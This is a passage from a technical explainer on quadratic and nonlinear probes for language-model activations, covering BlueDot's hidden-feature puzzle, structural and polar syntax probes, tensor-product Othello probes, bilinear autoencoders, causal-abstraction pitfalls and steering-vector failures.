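Only the sum of A₁₂ and A₂₁ matters, so we can set them equal and make A symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a set of eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, which are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. Each has its own eigenvalue λ, and in these terms the score is

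xᵀAx = λ₁(v₁ᵀx)² + λ₂(v₂ᵀx)² + …

A quadratic form is therefore a weighted sum of squared dot products. The signs of the eigenvalues determine the shape of the region it detects, as these examples in three dimensions show.

| Eigenvalues | Example | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Only one is nonzero | x₁² < 1 | A slab between two parallel planes |
| All have the same sign | x₁² + 4x₂² + 9x₃² < 1 | The inside of an ellipsoid |
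| Some are positive and some negative | x₁² + x₂² − x₃² < 1 | The inside of a hyperboloid, which widens without limit along the third axis |

A linear probe detects which side of a plane a point is on, while a single squared dot product measures how far the point is from the plane regardless of side, since 5 and −5 have the same square.

Testing whether two numbers are equal takes only one such square. If a and b have separate axes, the score −(a − b)² equals −a² + 2ab − b². Its matrix has −1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, with eigenvalues −2 along (1, −1)/√2 and 0 along (1, 1)/√2. The score is 0 for the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 3) and −4 for (1, 3) and (3, 1). A threshold of −½ therefore separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones, which no threshold on a single dot product can do. The points that score above −½ form a slab around the line a = b.

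Whether it is true that a is "larger" or "smaller" than b depends on the sign of s(a − b) = sa − sb, where s is +1 for "larger" and −1 for "smaller". As a quadratic form in s, a and b, this has eigenvalues of about 0.71, −0.71 and 0, so it belongs to the mixed-sign case. The small transformer that gave false statements longer vectors than true ones belongs to the same-sign case, because A can be the identity matrix, which makes the score the squared length of the vector.

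The bilinear form xᵀMy, which attention heads use, is also a quadratic form in the vector made by concatenating x and y. It gives zero weight to any product of two entries of x or two entries of y.

A quadratic form in x is an ordinary dot product between a list of weights and the list of all pairwise products of x's coordinates, so researchers can train a quadratic probe in the same way as a linear one. A vector of 64 numbers has 2,080 different products and one of 4,096 has about 8.4 million, so it often makes sense to reduce the vector to a few axes first.

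### The hidden feature in BlueDot's puzzle

The classifier in BlueDot's 2026 puzzle is a good test case. A fixed text encoder turns a short text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP uses them to predict eight features: number, question, colour, food, sentiment, country, person and body part. BlueDot told contestants that at one layer seven of the features each had a linear direction and one did not, and asked them to find the exception and explain how the model stored it.

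The exception was "country", which in the earlier example a linear probe read at chance (AUC 0.487) and a small neural network read almost perfectly (0.987). Linear probes on the same 64 activations, taken after the MLP's second layer, had an AUC of at least 0.995 for every other feature, including "question". The classifier stores the relational feature, "question", along a direction and the simpler one, "country", in some other way. This is somewhat surprising, because whether a text is a question can depend on word order, while a single name is usually enough to show that a text mentions a country.

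One solver tried the simplest explanations first. The best of 63 yes-or-no combinations of two other features matched the "country" feature on only 51.2% of texts. Assigning each text to the class with the nearer average vector was right 49.5% of the time. Vectors for texts that mention a country were shorter on average, and using length to separate the classes gave an AUC of 0.79, so distance from the centre mattered but didn't explain everything.

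The solver then reduced the activations to the eight axes of greatest variation and trained a quadratic probe, which had an AUC of 0.973. One of the probe's eigenvalues was positive and seven were negative. The largest in magnitude was −8.47, more than three times the size of the next, and the squared projection onto its eigenvector alone had an AUC of 0.944. Because this eigenvalue is negative, the score falls as the projection moves away from zero in either direction. The probe was therefore mostly detecting whether an activation lies in a slab around zero along that eigenvector.

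The dominant eigenvector had a cosine similarity of 0.87 with the direction for "food" and below 0.4 with the directions for the other features. When the solver squared the reading along the food direction itself, the result alone predicted "country" with an AUC of 0.976. Correlation between the labels can't explain this, because the four combinations of food and country were about equally common.

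Another solver described the same layer as storing the exclusive-or (XOR) of country and food. Simplified positions along the food axis show how the two descriptions are compatible.

| Text mentions | Position p | p² |
|---|---|---|
| Food only | +3 | 9 |
| Food and a country | +1 | 1 |
| A country only | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | −3 | 9 |

The sign of p shows whether the text mentions food, and a small p² means that it mentions a country. The average of p is zero whether or not the text mentions a country, so a linear probe for country does no better than chance.

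Let f be +1 if the text mentions food and −1 if not, and define c the same way for a country. The four positions in the table are p = 2f − fc. The product fc is −1 when exactly one of the two is present, so it is the XOR with its sign reversed. The axis holds both food and the XOR, with food twice as strong. Squaring gives p² = 5 − 4c, and multiplying by the food sign gives fp = 2 − c, so both results depend only on c. The two operations are nearly the same, because f is the sign of p and fp is its absolute value. When the XOR solver multiplied the reading by the food sign, accuracy for "country" rose from 43% to 93%.

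The two descriptions agree for this axis. They would differ if the XOR had its own axis at right angles to food, because the reading along the food direction would then contain only food, and its square would be useless for detecting "country". The AUC of 0.976 is strong evidence against that. The failed test of 63 combinations doesn't contradict the XOR description, because it looked for "country" among combinations of *other* features, whereas this XOR has "country" as an input.

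The XOR solver also probed neighbouring layers. A linear probe for "country" was 99% accurate after the first layer, 43% after the second and 96% after the third. Two ReLU neurons can undo the fold, since ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) = |p|. So this network represents "country" nonlinearly after the second layer, but along a single direction after the first and third. Changing the reading at the folded layer flipped the classifier's output, so later layers use it. The puzzle shows that a network can store a feature this way, but not how often ordinary training produces this, because BlueDot chose the classifier for this property.

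Filtering the data to texts about food could have hidden the problem. In the simplified positions, a linear probe trained only on those texts would read "country" perfectly, with a threshold between +1 and +3. All the other texts lie below that threshold, so the probe would label them all as mentioning a country.

### Squared distance and the parse tree

Quadratic forms have a longer history as probes for a relation between two words. One such relation is distance in a parse tree, which links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "The cat chases the mouse", an example from Zhou's (2026) lecture *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models*, "cat" and "mouse" both depend on "chases", and each "the" depends on its noun. The distance is therefore 2 between "cat" and "mouse" and 4 between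 the two articles.

Distance in the tree can differ greatly from distance in the text. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about the method, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in sequence, but the chef is out of food, not the store. In the tree, "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is four links away.

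Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for these distances in ELMo and BERT, two early language models. Their structural probe takes the activation vectors x and y of two words and learns a matrix B such that

‖B(x − y)‖² = (x − y)ᵀBᵀB(x − y)

is as close as possible to the number of links between the words. This is a quadratic form in the difference x − y, with A = BᵀB. It has no negative eigenvalues, because a squared length can't be negative. Multiplied out, it is xᵀAx + yᵀAy − 2xᵀAy, so it contains a quadratic form for each word and a bilinear form for the pair.

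Squared distance can equal the number of links between two words in a tree because of Pythagoras's theorem. Suppose each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. If "chases" is at the origin, "cat" can be at (1, 0, 0, 0), its article at (1, 1, 0, 0), "mouse" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and its article at (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference between the two articles is (1, 1, −1, −1). Its squared length is 4, the number of links between them, while its ordinary length is 2. In this layout, a word's squared distance from the origin is also its depth below the main verb, and Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe for depth on that basis.

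To rebuild the tree, one connects the closest pairs of words first and skips any link that would close a loop. According to Oliver's Notes, a set of web notes on probing, the probe in the original experiments recovered 79.8% of the links from BERT-base and 82.5% from the larger BERT on a standard collection of parsed newspaper text. Hewitt and Manning did not find such trees in baselines like word vectors that ignore context, so the probe was not simply learning to parse by itself.

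*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses this method, training one matrix B for each layer with a 64-dimensional output. The method could also help with sentence type. In "The dog that is barking can swim", the auxiliary "can" moves to form the question. It is one link from the main verb "swim" in the dependency tree, while "is" is three links away.

### Adding direction and type

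Squared distance is the same from x to y as from y to x. A structural probe therefore can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", which have the same distance between each pair of words. As Zhou points out, the depth probe can recover which word in a linked pair depends on the other, but not whether the dependent word is the subject or the object.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2024) adds this information with a polar probe, which uses the same vector B(x − y) but reads both its length and its direction. Training pushes vectors for the same type of link, such as verb and subject, to point the same way, and vectors for different types to lie at right angles. To classify a new link, the probe compares its vector with the average vector for each type and picks the closest match, ignoring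 sign. The sign then shows which word is the head, the one the other depends on.

The angle between two links predicted whether they had the same type with an AUC of 0.95 for the polar probe, 0.74 for the structural probe and 0.80 for the raw activations. On a model with random weights, the polar probe scored 0.50. The structural probe's low score is unsurprising, since it was not trained on types.

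A stricter measure is the share of links for which the probe gets both words, the direction and the type right. At layer 16 this was 70.2% for BERT-large, 60.6% for Mistral-7B and 62.9% for Llama-2-7B. The best probe for Llama had 128 dimensions, a small fraction of the model's activation space. It detected links about as well as the structural probe did, while also predicting their direction and type.

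The polar probe is partly linear. If V is the average vector for "subject of", the dot product of V with B(x − y) equals wᵀx − wᵀy, where w = BᵀV. This is one word's score minus the other's, like the subtraction that shows whether a is larger than b. (Dividing by length to get a cosine doesn't change the sign.) The probe needs products only to decide whether a link exists, since a subtraction can give the link's type and direction. Some of the type information may therefore be no more than word class. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that raw activations did well for this reason, since nouns and verbs already form separate clusters.

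Both probes are weaker than their overall scores suggest. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences, with the link between subject and verb as the target. Adverbs that put three words between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the polar probe declined more slowly. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", the nouns in between interfered. For links ten levels deep in the tree, the probes did no better than raw activations. The predictability of the words made little difference, and overall the probes were still far more accurate than the baselines.

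Accuracy also varies by type of link. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each type separately in five models. The probe recovered links to a passive auxiliary, such as "was" in "was eaten", much better than links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The two types are about equally common in the newspaper text. Most of the variation came from how far apart the linked words usually are and how varied the head words are.

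Those results held across the five models but not in a model trained on sentences with shuffled words, so the models evidently represent something about grammatical structure. The probe may be combining several narrower features, each useful for some types of link. If tree distance were a single quadratic feature that the models computed for any two words, the variety of the head words should not matter.

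### Binding a value to its place

The structural probe reads a relation from two activation vectors, but a model that has to answer at the last token often needs the same information in one vector. Simply adding the two vectors can lose the relation. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a scene with a duck and a capybara, where the sum of the two animals' vectors is the same whichever animal is on top of the other. The paper surveys ways to represent such relations and what each would mean for the search for features.

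One way is to multiply each vector by its own fixed matrix before adding:

r = Px + Qy

If v is the direction for "duck", then Pv is the direction for "the duck is on top" and Qv is the direction for "the duck is underneath". Either can be read with a dot product. Attention layers add together vectors of roughly this form. Qwen's method of comparing numbers fits this pattern because one head copies the size of the first number along a new direction, while the second number keeps its original direction.

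In such a code one concept has several directions, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A sparse autoencoder would have two "duck" features without showing that they are related. Echo features could also make a probe a poor guide to steering. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each token in this way. A probe for toxic language that reads only the final token, when that token is a harmless word, may learn the direction for "the previous word was toxic". The probe could predict well, but changing the activation along that direction might have little effect if the model relies more on the direction for "the current word is toxic".

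A model could also link two tokens with a shared label, much as a database links two records with an ID. Research from 2023 found signs that models give related tokens similar vectors in a small subspace. The labels might differ from one text to the next, with no fixed meaning for any direction. Only the distance between the two tokens' vectors, x and y, would matter. A probe can measure its square as ‖M(x − y)‖², the same formula the structural probe uses, but methods that look for meaningful directions would miss the link. Wattenberg and Viégas call such information "dark matter" and suggest training sparse dictionaries on differences between tokens as one way to look for relations.

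Unlike the sum x + y, the outer product xyᵀ, a table of every coordinate of x times every coordinate of y, distinguishes the order of x and y. Multiplying the table by either vector recovers the other up to scale, since (xyᵀ)y = ‖y‖²x. A linear function of the table can also test equality, because the sum of its diagonal is xᵀy, the same score an attention head can use to test for a match when every number has its own direction.

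The drawback of an outer product is its size. Two vectors of n numbers give a table of n² numbers, which a model would have to compress back into n. With m features for each vector there are also m² possible pairs, and a sparse autoencoder might never find the rare ones, such as Wattenberg and Viégas's example, "inspiring architecture". The two researchers found mixed evidence that trained networks use such products, and they present their arguments about echoes and dark matter as conjectures to test.

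### Tensor-product probes on Othello boards

Outer products are more useful when one half of each pair comes from a fixed list. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) applied this idea in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* to the Othello transformer that Nanda and colleagues had probed in 2023. Each square is a role with a vector r, and its state (empty, held by the player to move or held by the opponent) is a filler with a vector f. The board is represented by the sum of the outer products rfᵀ over all 64 squares, which they call the binding matrix.

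Suppose a board has two squares with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and black and white have filler vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). With black on the first square and white on the second, the binding matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the colours swapped, it has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the role and filler vectors without multiplying them would give (2, 2) for both boards.

The tensor-product probe learns a role vector r for each square, a filler vector f for each state, and a linear map that turns an activation vector into a binding matrix K. The score for a square and state is rᵀKf. Linear probes treat the 64 × 3 combinations as 192 unrelated directions and need 98,304 weights to reach 99% accuracy. The tensor-product probe reached the same accuracy with 56,582 weights, using 52 dimensions for the roles and two for the fillers. Compressing the linear probes to the same number of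 weights by a general method gave only 85% accuracy, so the saving depends on separating squares from states.

This score is bilinear in the role and the filler, but K is a linear function of the activation vector, so for any one square and state, rᵀKf is a dot product between the activation vector and a fixed direction. The directions that Lee and colleagues derived from the probe closely matched those of separately trained linear probes. The method shows how known directions are organized but doesn't reveal a feature that linear probes had missed.

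The square vectors capture some of the board's layout, which a list of directions does not. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board, although training included no information about the layout. The number of rows and columns between two squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity between their vectors, compared with 24% for a probe trained on artificial activations for the same boards, with random directions for each combination. Part of the layout in the vectors thus comes from the statistics of the game and part from the model's activations.

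Changing one square's filler in the binding matrix and mapping the change back to the activations also made the model predict the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors. Linear probes did equally well, so this test can't show whether the model separates squares from states, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does. They also acknowledge that a researcher has to know the roles and fillers in advance.

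The same method could describe a number comparison, with "first number" and "second number" as roles and the values as fillers, which would keep track of which number came first. But the binding matrix K is a sum of one contribution per token, so no dot product between K and a fixed matrix can determine whether the two numbers are equal. If the roles are at right angles and have length 1, r₁ᵀK returns the first filler and r₂ᵀK the second. Their dot product, r₁ᵀKKᵀr₂, tests whether they match, and it is a quadratic form in the entries of K.

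### A dictionary of quadratic forms

The probes so far need labels or a known structure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) looks for quadratic features without either. An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector x as a sum of a few directions. A bilinear autoencoder rebuilds the table xxᵀ, which holds every product of two coordinates of x, as a weighted sum of matrices from a learned dictionary. The weight of each matrix W is the quadratic form xᵀWx. For vectors of 1,024 numbers the table has over a million entries, but an algebraic shortcut gives the reconstruction error without building the table.

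How much structure they impose on the matrices W defines three hypotheses about how a model stores features:

- In the atomic version, every matrix is built from one direction w, and the score is (wᵀx)². Each feature is a slab detector, like the one for "country".
- The composite version lets each matrix combine a few directions from a shared pool, so that it can detect ellipsoids and hyperboloids.
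- The quadratic version allows any mixture of the pool.

The days of the week, arranged in a circle, show why the composite version might help. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers the circle with many separate directions. The quadratic form x₁² + x₂², which has two equal eigenvalues, has the same value everywhere on the circle, so a single dictionary entry can pick out the whole plane. The score is therefore the same for every day, but projecting activations onto the two eigenvectors shows which day it is.

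Dooms and colleagues trained dictionaries of 8,192 entries on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. At every layer they tested, the quadratic version had the lowest error, followed by the composite and then the atomic version. Results were similar on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with one billion parameters, though all the methods did worse on Llama, whose vectors are twice as long. In most cases the bilinear autoencoders also rebuilt the products better than an ordinary sparse autoencoder did, but that comparison favours them somewhat because they are trained to rebuild products. The order of the three versions is also weak evidence, because the quadratic version includes the composite as a special case and the composite includes the atomic, so each has more freedom to fit than the one it includes.

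Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite entries well, and many needed only one. One entry responded to specific years, and another to words for the USA, with small clusters for the separate tokens of "U.S.". A third was positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for "for" in other contexts. The entries of the unrestricted quadratic version used nearly all the dimensions, so low-dimensional shapes appeared only when training required them. Dooms and colleagues read the results as evidence that features with several dimensions are common, but they haven't yet tested whether the model uses these features by changing them during a run.

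Individual entries also depend on the training settings. They agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training rewarded sparse scores, while the overall subspaces agreed by more than 90% at similar settings. The set of products an autoencoder keeps is therefore much better established than its division into features, and a particular ellipsoid may come from one of several equally good ways to divide the same space.

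They also prove that quadratic features are far more selective than linear ones at the same threshold. For a random vector of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, the chance that (wᵀx)² exceeds ½ is about 10⁻⁵⁶ times the chance that wᵀx does. This gap comes from the choice of thresholds and doesn't show an advantage for quadratic features. A square above ½ requires a dot product above 0.71 in size, and a linear feature with its threshold at 0.71 is half as likely to fire as the quadratic one.

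Products of a vector's entries cannot distinguish x from −x. For example, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give a table with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Dooms and colleagues see this as a benefit when a model uses both ends of an axis for one concept, because an ordinary sparse autoencoder needs two entries for it. The loss is serious when the sign carries the meaning. On the food axis in BlueDot's classifier, squaring keeps the "country" information but loses the "food" information. A squared reading of a truth direction would likewise show how strongly a statement is marked as true or false, but not which.

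The full table loses less information than a single square, because it determines x up to an overall sign. If some coordinate k is positive for every text, then −x never occurs, and the product kp has the same sign as the reading p. A composite entry can calculate this product, since (k + p)² − (k − p)² = 4kp, but an atomic entry can't. A bilinear autoencoder could therefore still represent truth or food with a sign, but it would need a form with a positive and a negative eigenvalue, whereas an ordinary linear probe needs only one direction.

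## How to tell whether a model represents a feature nonlinearly

When a nonlinear probe reads a feature much better than a linear probe does, the model may store the feature nonlinearly, or it may store only the values from which the probe computes it. For example, if a layer holds the numbers a and b and the sign s for "larger" or "smaller" on separate axes, a small neural network probe can learn to multiply s by a − b even if the language model never does. The probe's accuracy alone can't show which explanation is correct.

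### The Othello board

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of an Othello board from the activations of a transformer trained on game records. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, could identify whether each square was empty, black or white, but linear probes did poorly. When the researchers changed the activations so that the nonlinear probes' output matched a different board, the model's predicted moves changed too. The model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly and to use that representation to predict moves.

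As described earlier, Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes worked once the labels said whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc's colour depends on that fact and on whose turn it is:

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | black |
| Black | opponent | white |
| White | player to move | white |
| White | opponent | black |

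Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and let r be +1 for the mover's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A disc is black when t·r is +1. If t and r have separate axes, no linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations of t and r correctly, as with XOR. A linear probe trained only on Black's turns would classify colour perfectly on those turns but misclassify every disc on White's turns.

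The nonlinearity came from the researchers' choice to label discs by colour. Legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the mover, so colour itself is of little use for predicting them. Li's intervention still worked because changing a disc's colour while the turn stays the same also changes whose disc it is. An intervention guided by a nonlinear probe can therefore succeed even when the model represents the feature linearly.

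This case and nonlinear storage can have the same algebra, but they differ in how the rest of the network uses the underlying signals. In BlueDot's classifier, "country" was also a product of two signals, but later layers turned the product into a direction and used it to answer. Trying other labels is a quick first check, although failing to find a linear label doesn't show that none exists.

### Ruling out memorization

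A flexible probe may also memorize its task. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019, in which each word gets a random label that stays the same in training and testing. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If selectivity is low, the probe could have reached its accuracy on the real task by memorizing words.

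Li and Subramani used this control in their study of 25 models. Selectivity was 0.4–0.6 for inflection in most languages but near zero for a word's dictionary form, which they interpret as memorization. However, a probe can learn a word's random label only if the activations identify the word, and predicting its dictionary form requires almost the same information. The low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the models fail to represent word identity.

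For a relation between tokens, the control should give each pair, such as (580, 570), a random label, because a probe could memorize pairs. Testing on pairs that never appeared in training checks for memorization more directly. Neither check rules out that the probe computes the relation itself, because a probe too small to memorize thousands of pairs can still multiply s by a − b.

Balanced data helps with that problem, but only for linear probes, which can't exceed 75% accuracy unless the model has already combined the wording with the numbers. A nonlinear probe can do the combining itself, so its success doesn't show that the model combined them.

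*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) reviews other attempts to settle how complex a probe should be, none of which ended the dispute. Some researchers plotted probe accuracy against complexity, while others measured how compactly the labels could be encoded using the probe.

### Comparing layers

Training linear and nonlinear probes at every layer can show when a model computes a feature. If the nonlinear probe succeeds early and the linear probe catches up later, the early layers probably held only the information needed to compute the feature. If the linear probe succeeds, fails and then succeeds again, the middle layers probably stored the feature nonlinearly, as BlueDot's network did. If the linear probe never catches up, the comparison is inconclusive, because the model may store the feature nonlinearly throughout or may never compute it, as with colour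 in Othello.

Li and Subramani subtracted the accuracy of linear probes from that of nonlinear probes. For inflection, the difference ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 in mT5 and a family of small single-language models, and was zero or slightly negative in the Qwen2.5 models. These results are consistent with a linear representation of inflection at every layer.

They also conclude that word identity becomes increasingly nonlinear in deeper layers, but the evidence is weak because the linear probe was well ahead of the nonlinear one. The differences they report for word identity are −0.2 to −0.5 across languages. The linear probe's accuracy fell with depth, in Turkish from about 0.95 to 0.25, and the small neural networks used as nonlinear probes declined less. As a result, the linear probe's lead was largest in the early layers and shrank later, which is only weak evidence for a nonlinear code.

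The gap between two probes depends on their design as well as on the model, which may explain the negative numbers. The neural network had to pass everything through 64 hidden units before choosing among thousands of words. With activations of 1,536 numbers and, say, 5,000 words, it has only about 420,000 weights, while the linear probe has about 7.7 million. The neural network is therefore more restricted in this respect, even though it is nonlinear. A random forest, which is also nonlinear, identified inflection with only 65–90% accuracy, below the linear probe.

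### Transfer along a curve

If a quantity lies along one direction, a probe for that direction should work across the quantity's whole range. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the average of a list of numbers. The study gave Llama-3.2-1B long sequences of random whole numbers drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched that curve.

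For sequences of a fixed length, an average is a sum of one score per token, so it is not an interaction feature. Yet the activations for averages from 300 to 700 lay along a curve. In this example, the form of the feature in the input did little to determine its form in the activations.

Linear probes, one for each of nine averages, identified the correct average 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last, so each average had a direction that could identify it. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs further along the curve, which the researchers take as a sign of curvature.

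That decline is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe with a fixed threshold would fail on distant values even if they lay on a perfectly straight line. A probe that separates 300 from 350 would put its threshold near 325, and so would place both 400 and 450 on the same side. AUC would be a fairer score because it doesn't depend on the threshold. The probes' directions are better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues found that they turned gradually as the average changed and needed several dimensions, whereas on a straight line they would all be parallel or opposite.

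Transfer to new wording is a separate test. A probe may fail on a new template because it learned a shortcut or because the model stores the feature along a different direction there. For example, truth directions turned by almost 90 degrees when Poulis and colleagues put a question before each statement. Training a new linear probe on the new template can separate the two explanations, because it should succeed if only the direction has changed.

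### Moving along the curve or cutting across it

Researchers can test a proposed shape by moving an activation along it and comparing the result with that of moving along a straight path between the same endpoints. Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer activations for sequences averaging 300 toward those for sequences averaging 700. When the model's predictions averaged 500 on the straight path, they were spread much too widely. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread closer to the original.

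A wide spread may still be a natural state for this model. When a sequence switched from an average of 300 to an average of 700, the model's predictions quickly moved to the new average, but their spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The straight path leaves the curve formed by sequences with a standard deviation of 100, but it may pass through states that the model enters when it is uncertain.

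*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares the two paths in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The researchers averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, then fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

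| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They then steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve from Tuesday to Friday, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along straight paths, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and tokens unrelated to the question sometimes became more likely than any single day.

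Part of this result follows from the method. The curve passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, and layer 28 of 32 is close to the output, so those answers should appear along the way. The reverse test gives stronger evidence. The researchers searched for activations that would move the outputs smoothly from one answer to the next, without specifying a path through activation space, and the resulting paths bent like the activation curve.

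These comparisons show that a single direction controls such features poorly. The activations could still be sums of scaled features, because a feature that follows a curve in a subspace of a few dimensions can be added to the rest of the vector.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

To intervene on a feature, researchers need to find the part of the activation vector that holds it. In causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm, they learn a reversible map that re-expresses the vector in new coordinates. They run the network on two inputs, copy one or more of the new coordinates from the second run into the first, and convert the vector back. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, those coordinates may represent one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers usually use a rotation, which assumes that each variable lies along fixed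 directions, but the framework also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter and colleagues proved that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm that solves the same task as the network can pass this test, so passing is not evidence that the network uses that algorithm. The proof assumes that the inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each output, every layer has some activation that produces it, that the algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers, and that the network solves the task. Roughly, because each input has its own activation vector, a flexible map can recognize the input and arrange the coordinates to make each swap produce the required output.

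One experiment used a task about equality, which is an interaction feature. A small network received four short lists of numbers and had to say whether the lists matched within both the first pair and the last pair, or within neither. Rotations located the two equality judgments well in the early layers but much less well in the third. With a nonlinear map, the difference between layers vanished. The most complex map also passed more than 80% of the tests on a network with random weights, where guessing would pass about half.

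Language models gave similar results. The task was to continue sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned an algorithm for this task with untrained Pythia models of every size the researchers tested. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

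The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. The learned maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. One of the algorithms for the equality task also stayed near 50% with every map, probably because the nonlinear map was still too small. Sutter and colleagues lean toward the linear account of the language-model results but acknowledge that they can't justify this preference formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

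Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem in their reply, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the model does on inputs outside the original test. For example, if a model has a variable for "this price is between the two limits", the same variable should work when the prices change from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. A map that has merely fitted the training inputs gives no reason to expect this.

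They suggest that linear maps may be a good choice partly because such maps are closer to how the network itself works, but they don't rule out curved representations. They knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, counting multidimensional features as linear. The character count in Claude, which other researchers described later in 2025, is not a counterexample by that standard, because swapping the count within a six-dimensional linear subspace was enough to change the line break.

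### Linear maps can mislead too

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one feature. Suppose an activation vector is (g, n), where g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and n is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one. The model ignores g and writes "are" when n is positive and "is" when n is negative. "The man next to the counter" gives (−1, −1), so the model continues with "is".

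We can instead use the new coordinates z = g and w = n − g. The sentence about the man has z = −1 and w = 0, and the same sentence about a woman has z = 1 and w = −2. Copying z from the woman's sentence into the man's gives z = 1 and w = 0. Converting back gives g = 1 and n = w + g = 1, so the model writes "are". The swap seems to show that gender controls whether the verb is plural, although the model doesn't use gender to choose the verb.

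The researchers found a map of this kind in Pythia 1B. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on two-digit sums, looking for a feature that represents whether the last digits carry a one. In 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. They could not find such a feature using rotations alone, but they did when the map could also stretch and mix two coordinates.

The researchers moved activations to many points in that two-dimensional space. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but moving activations along the other diagonal shifted the answer by ten. For subject-verb number agreement, a genuine feature, the same direction separated the sentences and changed the verb.

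Removing two random dimensions left Llama's accuracy on the sums at 99.1%, and removing the two suspicious dimensions lowered it only to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that Llama doesn't use the suspicious dimensions for addition, but it isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model can compensate for what a researcher removes. Compensation could also occur when Qwen's comparison directions are removed, so the separate evidence from its attention heads and neurons is important.

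### Steering vectors that fail

Steering failures are a more practical sign that one direction may not be enough. Braun studied a method in which a researcher takes pairs of texts with and without a behaviour, averages the differences between their activations, and adds that average to the model's activations as it runs. The effect often varies between inputs, and on some inputs it is the opposite of the intended one.

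Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in nearly the same direction as their average. Seven kinds of training prompt gave steering vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall, and these vectors tended to succeed on the same behaviours.

The Othello labels show how the failures Braun attributes to using a single direction could arise without any curved representation. Suppose a researcher wants to steer one disc from white to black, using pairs of boards that differ only in that disc. On Black's turns the change moves r from −1 to +1, a difference of +2. On White's turns the difference is −2. If three quarters of the pairs come from Black's turns, the average difference is +1. Adding it pushes the disc toward black on Black's turns and toward white on White's. The differences vary in direction, as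 in Braun's unreliable cases, even though the model stores t and r linearly. The steering fails because its target is the disc's colour, which depends on both t and r.

Unreliable steering therefore has several possible causes. The behaviour might lie on a curve, combine two linear features, or be several features that share a name, as rhetorical questions seem to be. The vector might also follow a direction that predicts the behaviour but has little influence on later layers. Braun's measurements show which behaviours are hard to steer, but they don't distinguish between these causes.

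### Does every mechanism reduce to directions?

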